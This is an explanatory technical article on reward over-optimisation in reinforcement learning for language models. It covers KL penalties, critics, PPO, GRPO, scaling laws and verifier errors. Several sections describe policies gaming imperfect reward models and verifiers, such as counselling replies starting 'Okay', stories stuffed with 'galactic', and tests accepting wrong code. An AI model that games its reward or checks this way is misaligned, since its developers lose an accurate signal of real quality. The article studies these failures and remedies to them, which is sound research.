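# Reward over-optimisation, KL penalties and learned critics in reinforcement learning for language models

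## What is KL-regularised reinforcement learning, and what does a critic do in it?

KL-regularised reinforcement learning trains a language model to give responses that earn higher scores, with a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. The scores come from a model of human preferences, from another AI system acting as a judge, or from a program that checks answers. These scores only approximate what the developers want, so the model can learn to give bad responses that score well. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, and the penalty is the usual guard against it.

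Some versions of the method also train a second network, the critic, to predict the final score while the response is still incomplete. The critic makes errors in predicting the score, and these need different remedies from errors in the score itself.

### The policy, the reference and the reward

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let x be the prompt, y the finished response, yₜ its t-th token, and sₜ the prompt plus every token before the t-th. The model gives each possible next token a probability π(yₜ | sₜ). In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, sₜ is a state and the next token is an action. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses a formulation in which only the choice of token is random, and adding yₜ to sₜ determines the next state. (Agents that call tools are an exception, because the tools' output also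 enters the text.) The probability of a whole response, π(y | x), is the product of its token probabilities.

The proxy reward r(x, y) is a single number for the finished response. It stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers want but cannot compute during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) sorts the training methods by where this number comes from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically uses a reward model, a network fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model supplies the judgments. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses automatic checks, such as comparing the final answer with a known correct one or running a program's unit tests. The mathematics is the same for all three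 methods.

A reward model's scores have no natural zero. Developers usually fit the model so that the predicted chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt therefore doesn't change how well the model fits the data (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, π_ref. According to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the reference is usually the model from which reinforcement learning starts, which has already been trained to imitate example answers. It normally stays fixed, but some developers update it during training. DeepSeek-AI, for example, replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps when training the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1*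 (2025).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Because the average is taken over the policy's own responses, the divergence is large when the policy often writes responses that the reference would rarely write. For example, if the policy always gives one response, and the reference gave that response a probability of 1%, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Since π(y | x) is a product of token probabilities, the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, so training code can apply the penalty token by token.

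### The objective and its optimum

Training seeks the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation is over responses from π and β is a positive number, the price of one nat in units of reward. The case for paying this price is statistical. A reward model learns from responses that the reference policy, or something like it, wrote, and it is most accurate near them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives this as the reason for the penalty in RLHF, and drops the penalty (β = 0) for rewards that come from a rule-based checker.

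The optimum has a closed form. Define a candidate policy

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π⋆/π_ref) + β log Z. Put this into the objective, and π_ref cancels:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π⋆)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is the unique optimum. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) contains this proof. Zhao derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

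The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 1.65 when β = 2 and by 7.4 when β = 0.5. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, while a β near zero concentrates probability on the highest-scoring response that the reference can produce. A response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its score, although probabilities in neural language models are rarely exactly zero, even when they are extremely small. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels against Z(x), so it doesn't matter here that a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point.

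*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. It also notes that commonly used algorithms optimise surrogates that only approximate this objective. Perfect optimisation would reach π⋆, but a real run may stop short of it or end at a different policy.

### Over-optimisation with three responses

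Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Response A is useless but harmless, and its proxy reward and true reward are both 0. Response B is good, and both its rewards are 1. Response C is bad, but the reward model scores it highly, so its proxy reward is 3 while its true reward is −3. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01.

For β = 1, the formula multiplies these by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(3) ≈ 20.1, giving weights of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing by their sum, 1.69, gives the new probabilities. The other rows of the table follow the same way.

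| Policy | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | −1.45 | 2.21 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table. The true reward rises slightly to a maximum of about 0.286 near β = 2.7, then falls far below its starting value, a small example of over-optimisation. At first the extra probability goes mostly to B, because the reference writes B 29 times as often as C. But the exponential multiplies the probability of C relative to B by exp(2/β). Once β drops below about 0.59, that factor exceeds 29 and C becomes more likely than B.

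Every row is the exact optimum of its objective, so the problem comes entirely from one wrong score in the proxy reward. The proxy reward and the KL divergence are not enough to find the best β, because the formula for π⋆ does not include the true reward. Experiments with real reward models have produced curves that rise and fall in the same way.

### Values, advantages and the critic

With only three possible responses, we can write down π⋆ directly. A real model has far too many, so training uses samples instead. The policy generates some responses, the reward function scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring ones less likely. But the update uses one score for all of a response's hundreds or thousands of tokens, most of which had little effect on that score.

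The value of an unfinished response is the average final score that the current policy would get by completing it:

V(sₜ) = E[r(x, y) | sₜ]

The advantage of a token is the expected score after choosing it, minus the expected score before the choice. For plain text with one score at the end, this comes to

A(sₜ, yₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A token has a positive advantage if it raises the expected final score.

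Suppose that, in the three-response example without the KL penalty, B and C open with the same token and A opens with a different one. Before the first token, the value under the reference policy is the expected proxy reward, 0.32. After the shared opening, the value is 0.32/0.30, or 1.07, so that opening has an advantage of 0.75. Continuing to C then has an advantage of 3 − 1.07 = 1.93, and continuing to B has an advantage of 1 − 1.07 = −0.07. These advantages are exact, but they still push the policy from the good response, B, to the bad one, C, so even a critic that predicts the proxy reward perfectly gives no protection against a bad proxy.

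Computing V exactly for a prefix would mean averaging over every way of finishing it. A critic, or value model, is a network that estimates V. Developers often build the critic by giving a language model an output that produces one number at each token. They train it alongside the policy to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and a target. The simplest target is the score that the finished response receives. The critic is typically the same size as the policy, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

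A reward model and a critic are both networks that take text as input and return a number. The reward model scores a finished response and stays fixed during the run. The critic predicts that score from a prefix, and the right prediction depends on how the policy would continue. In the example, the shared opening of B and C is worth 1.07 under the reference policy but 2.31 under the optimum for β = 0.5, which usually continues to C. The critic therefore has to be updated as the policy changes, because a critic that was exactly right at the start would end up more than a point too low, even with the same reward model.

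A few systems blur this division. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) includes a variant that retrains the reward model between rounds, and process reward models, which Besta and colleagues also describe, score each intermediate step of a solution. These step scores are still part of what training maximises, whereas a critic's output is only a forecast of the reward.

### Generalised advantage estimation

With a critic in hand there are several ways to estimate an advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined them into one formula, known as GAE. They developed it for simulated walking robots. Language-model training usually sets its discount on later rewards to 1 (no discount), and the formula then starts from the one-step change in the critic's prediction,

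δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V is the critic's estimate, rₜ is the reward that arrives at token t (zero until the last token, if there is only a final score), and V counts as zero after the end. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of these changes:

Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel in pairs, and the estimate is the observed final score minus V(sₜ). With λ = 0, only the first term remains, so before the last token the estimate is the difference between two consecutive predictions. Values of λ between 0 and 1 mix these two estimates. Using the critic's later predictions in place of observed rewards is called bootstrapping.

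The choice of λ can determine whether training encourages or discourages a token. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.5 before the first token of a three-token response, 0.6 before the second and 0.2 before the third, and the response turns out to be correct and earns a reward of 1. The changes from each prediction to the next, and from the last prediction to the reward, are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.8. With λ = 0, the second token's advantage is −0.4, so training discourages it because the critic's prediction fell after it. With λ = 1, its advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so training encourages it because the response succeeded. The λ = 0 signal is better if the critic was right that the token was a blunder and the policy recovered by luck, but it is false if the critic was mistaken.

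Estimates that rely on observed outcomes are noisy because the final score depends on the random sampling of every later token. Bootstrapping from the critic's predictions reduces this noise, but when λ is below 1, an inaccurate critic biases the update.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard algorithm that trains a critic beside the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to take several optimisation steps on each batch of data without letting the policy jump too far. Let π_old be the policy that produced the batch, and let ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ)/π_old(yₜ | sₜ) be the factor by which the update has changed a token's probability. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

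min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

where "clip" forces ρₜ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage earns nothing more once its probability has fallen by 20%. The minimum matters when an update has moved a token the wrong way. The unclipped term is then the smaller one, so the objective still registers the damage and the gradient can undo it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and running with no limit at all averaged −0.39.

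It would be a mistake to take clipping for the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two as similar in spirit, and both do discourage large moves, but they measure from different places. Clipping limits each update relative to π_old, which moves along with the training. A policy can take a thousand small permitted steps and end up anywhere. Only the penalty towards π_ref charges for the total distance, and so only the penalty enters the formula for π⋆. (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping, which averaged 0.74 at best. It too measured from the previous policy.)

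In RLHF, PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty of β log[π(yₜ | sₜ)/π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)] from the reward at each token. The critic must then predict the final score minus the penalties still to come. A full setup uses four large models: the policy and critic, which are trained, and the reference and reward models, which are kept fixed.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, removes the critic. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score does the critic's job. If response i scores rᵢ, every token in it gets the advantage

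Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A variant called Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, leaves out the division:

Âᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the group

The second form is close to PPO's estimate with λ = 1, since both subtract a baseline from the observed score. But the group mean estimates only the value of the prompt, while a critic gives a new estimate at every token. GRPO therefore cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response, and it gets no learning signal from the scores when all the responses in a group score the same.

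Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. If four in eight are correct, each has an advantage of 1 under GRPO and 0.5 under Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, for large groups, a small improvement on a prompt with success rate p has weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and weight 1 under Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, an improvement at a success rate of 1% therefore counts about five times as much as one at 50%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this as a bias. Both methods have the same end point, with every prompt solved, so the disagreement is about which prompts to prioritise during training.

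According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term, which keeps it out of the advantage. DeepSeek-AI also noted that PPO's version sums the penalty over all the tokens of a response, which may discourage long responses.

### From critics to groups and back

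PPO with a critic dominated early training from human feedback. *DeepSeekMath* proposed GRPO in 2024, mainly because a critic as large as the policy needs so much memory and computation. DeepSeek-AI used GRPO for its V2 and V3 models before the reasoning model R1 made it famous in January 2025. The R1 report added that a model reasoning at length may revise what it wrote earlier, so the start of a response is a poor guide to its final score. Most of the R1 replications listed in the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO, and open-source developers largely abandoned critics, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). Critics began to return in 2025. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) traces their return through two methods from that year: VC-PPO, which trains the critic before the policy starts to learn, and VAPO, which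 also adjusts λ to the length of the response. Long tasks with tools gave developers another reason to use critics, because group methods have to wait for the slowest response in each group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used one response per prompt and updated the critic twice for every update of the policy. This method was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. *Li²SAO* (2026) begins with group comparisons and switches to the critic once the critic's predictions are accurate enough.

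## How does true quality change as a learned reward model is optimised?

The three-response example listed the true reward of every response, but in a real run these rewards are unknown. Tracking quality directly means asking people to judge new samples at every stage of training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead of people. Most later measurements copy their design.

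### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues call the gold reward model, has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Its score is, by definition, the true reward in the experiment. A GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on example answers, generated pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and the variance of the gold scores to one, so a gain of 1 means one standard deviation.

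They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in almost all runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but the picked responses follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones, at a KL divergence of

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If no two responses tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. If u is the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single random response and has density n uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n. The divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹), or log n + (n − 1) log u, under the second density, where log u averages −1/n. The divergence is 1.4 nats for 10 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

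One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When responses were ranked by a proxy with only 12 million parameters, the best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. Scores on a single prompt are erratic, and the best of 30,000, about potholes, scored well on both measures. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

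### Two fitted laws

In those averages the true reward rises, peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. With d = √KL as the distance from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the true reward with

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to the curves separately for each method. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β describes the over-optimisation that reduces them. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which was zero in these runs.

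The true reward peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The gain there is 1.0. With a worse reward model that has the same α but β = 0.32, true quality peaks at d = 1.25, or about 12 samples, and the gain is only 0.5.

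| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain, β = 0.16 | Gain, β = 0.32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.93 | −0.67 |

For reinforcement learning with α = 0.42 and β = 0.14, true quality peaks at d = exp(2) = 7.4, or 55 nats, with a gain of 1.03. It would return to its starting level at d = exp(3) = 20, or about 400 nats.

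The best-of-n law extrapolated well. Gao and colleagues chose its form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new points fell close to the curve. The reinforcement learning law has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate for small d. They kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward with either method.

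### What moves the peak

True quality peaked higher with larger reward models. In best-of-n sampling, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every reward model size and only β fell as size increased, so the peak was higher and came after more optimisation. A developer could therefore fit the constants on small reward models and estimate how far they can safely optimise against a larger one.

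More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Guessing gives 0.693. Gao and colleagues expected larger reward models to need fewer comparisons to improve noticeably on chance, but saw no substantial sign of this. They warned that this could be a quirk of their set-up because other internal results disagreed.

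Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true reward was nearly the same. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that stronger policies are no better at exploiting a reward model.

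KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning had a much higher divergence than best-of-n when it reached the same true reward, and also when it began to over-optimise. Best-of-n only selects among responses from the starting policy, so its divergence grows with log n. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, and without a penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to reward, because a policy can change its phrasing without affecting either the proxy or the true reward. The two methods look much more alike when true reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. In a side test, adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early.

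### Why random error does not explain the decline

"When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" is the usual statement of Goodhart's law. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four kinds in 2018, and the simplest, regressional Goodhart, needs nothing more than random error in the measure. Suppose the proxy reward is X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses whose proxy reward is c, the average true reward is

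E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the proxy reward is the true reward plus noise, responses with a high proxy reward tend to have both a high true reward and positive noise, in proportion to the two variances. If the variances are equal, a response with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, the expected true reward is 1.

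Under regressional Goodhart, raising the proxy reward still raises the true reward, but more slowly, and the proxy reward becomes too optimistic. Gao and colleagues proved this for normal noise, and approximately for noise confined to a small range. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so either the noise was of some other type or another effect was at work.

They think the main cause was extremal Goodhart, where optimisation leads the policy to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping. If they are right, β mostly reflects such failures, and it falls as reward models get larger because larger ones are more robust. They did not test this interpretation separately. They also warned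 that their laws might not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, which their models were not.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on human choices without first fitting a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reuses the earlier formula r = β log(π⋆/π_ref) + β log Z, where β is the penalty weight, and treats β log(π/π_ref) as the policy's implicit reward. Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The β log Z term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.

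Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO and two relatives that use different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, trying seven values of β for each method, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference, the win rate rose and then dropped. With a weak penalty, most policies performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

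The 2022 reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and then a fall in win rate but provide little evidence for the logarithmic term. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and the largest was the least prone to over-optimisation. This agrees with the 2022 result on reward-model size, since the policy in these methods is also the reward model.

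Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose the data for a prompt contain two comparisons, one preferring A to B and one preferring B to A, and nobody has rated C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probabilities, every policy that also gives them equal probabilities minimises the loss. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore fits the data exactly as well as one that gives them 5% each and C 90%. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

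### Tests with current reward models

True quality still rises and then falls in recent work. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, on counselling and short-story writing. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgments, and the story reward model on human preferences between stories. Both reward-model scores kept rising over the 200 steps, but benchmark scores peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 on MindEval, an outside benchmark for counselling, and from 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative-writing benchmark. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

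Unlike the 2022 gold model, these benchmarks were not used to label the reward models' training data, so the decline is not limited to the synthetic design. The benchmark scores come from language-model judges, but the decline remained when the counselling judge was replaced with either of two others.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provided the scaling law for data size that was missing in 2022. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters. Their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that any n up to 8,192 could reach. This peak grew with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Log M fit almost as well for that proxy but clearly worse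 for the larger ones. Increasing M from 30,000 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 11%.

They also derived a ceiling that accounts for this. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of m independent responses then beats the average by about σ√(2 log m). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which perhaps a share p is relevant to a given prompt, and nothing in the data distinguishes the others from average. A policy limited to K nats faces a separate ceiling of σ√(2K). Together,

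gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The √K part matches the early rise in the 2022 curves. The formula also implies that the useful amount of KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data, and that going beyond it risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues saw no obvious threshold at 2,000 comparisons. A single smooth curve fits proxies trained on fewer or more comparisons than that, which suggests that the threshold was specific to the older models. But they only reselected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so nobody has yet tested the law in a training run.

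Some of the other 2022 findings have held up better than others. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies using language models that pick the better of two stories. These proxy reward models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward. The results are Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. Larger reward models again helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and proxies that answer without reasoning first, the peak rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter proxy to 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

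The effect of policy size is less certain. When the proxy generated reasoning before its verdict, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130, though the 8-billion policy's peak rating was the highest of the four. Larger policies may therefore find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. This doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result, which concerned the KL divergence at the peak, not the number of steps. The KL records from the newer experiment are too heavily processed to show whether the two results conflict.

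Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation. Raychev and colleagues, however, found that a proxy's test accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the resulting policy. Proxies that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but those that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within one proxy's training run, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The size of the direct-answer proxies' advantage is doubtful, because the gold model also answers directly and belongs to the same model family. A different judge preferred the policies trained with direct-answer proxies in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

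### Retraining the reward model during optimisation

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar responses, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on what the policy now writes and retrain it. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this. Split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k, with a fresh reward model in each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the total gain is

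k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

With the earlier values of α = 0.42 and β = 0.14, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from 1.03 to about 2.5. Of the two coefficients, only β appears in the extra term, so retraining would not change the losses from regressional Goodhart. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because log k grows without limit.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. After one round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds, the true reward stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap between the proxy and true rewards had narrowed. But improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation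 remained in every variant.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its original state each round worked best. Policies that carried on from the previous round, as the 2022 calculation assumes, often could not recover once they had over-optimised. These policies' average true reward in the third and fourth rounds never exceeded zero.

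The reward model can also be retrained continuously. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both the reward model and a Gemma policy with 9 billion parameters after every 64 simulated human choices. Their full method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary training on 200,000, although part of this reduction came from picking the most informative pairs to ask about. Earlier continuous methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every learning signal prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

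Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's responses can also do harm. A policy that exploits an error in the reward model also influences how that model changes. Ordinary training ignores this influence, and they show mathematically that retraining can then reinforce the error. In their simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. Those simulations kept only the 50 most recent samples, whereas the best variant of Wolf and colleagues kept every sample. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained with a correction for the influence, won 63% of decided comparisons against standard training when the correction could consult the true preferences, and 55% when it could not.

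Baldo and colleagues tried one round of retraining the reward model on their counselling task. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000, each pairing a response free of the known exploits with one that contained at least one. The labels for the new pairs came from the old reward model and an AI judge, with no new human judgments. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one, at 78.6% against 78.5%. The policy exploited it too, mostly in different ways, and the benchmark score again rose and then fell. Monitoring for exploits during the run did help. Every five steps, a second language model looked for bad behaviours that the reward model was encouraging and wrote penalties for them. With the original reward model, this brought the final MindEval score to 3.80, above the peak of 3.69 reached without penalties.

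## Do verifiers and AI judges get exploited too?

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the learned reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, credit DeepSeek-R1 with showing that training with such checks can produce strong reasoning models with less risk of exploitation than training with a learned reward model. Where no program can check the answer, developers often use another language model as a judge.

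Verifiers and AI judges can accept a wrong response, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. For example, a program that compares answers character by character will reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the stored solution is (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. Unit tests produce false positives because they cover only some inputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Some AI judges accept a lone "{" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

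### Random errors

An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about it. Suppose a verifier accepts correct responses with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. With c = 1 for a correct response and c = 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

E[r] = b + (a − b)c

As long as the verifier accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones, correct responses still earn more on average, so errors weaken the signal but don't change which responses are best. If the verifier is wrong 20% of the time in both directions, it accepts 80% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, and the gap in average reward shrinks to 60% of its true size.

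Plesner and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for its group of responses with probability p. A reversal turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, which has the correct sign for any p below 0.5. On 90 held-out problems, the model scored 48.7 out of 100 before training and 89.0 after training with correct rewards. Error rates up to 20% lowered the trained score by less than one point, 30% lowered it by two points, and 40% lowered it substantially. The estimates of the smaller losses are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than correct rewards to 1.8 points better.

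Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise because the responses either keep their ranking or exactly invert it. Plesner and colleagues reversed individual test results independently, which scrambles the ranking within a group. At a 10% error rate, this lowered the final score to 0.852, compared with 0.883 for whole-group reversals. The lower figure comes from only two runs.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

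A systematic error depends on the content of the response, so the policy can change how often it happens. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into an otherwise exact verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, whose accuracy rose from about 20% to 90% when the verifier made no errors. Random errors delayed this rise but had little effect on the final accuracy.

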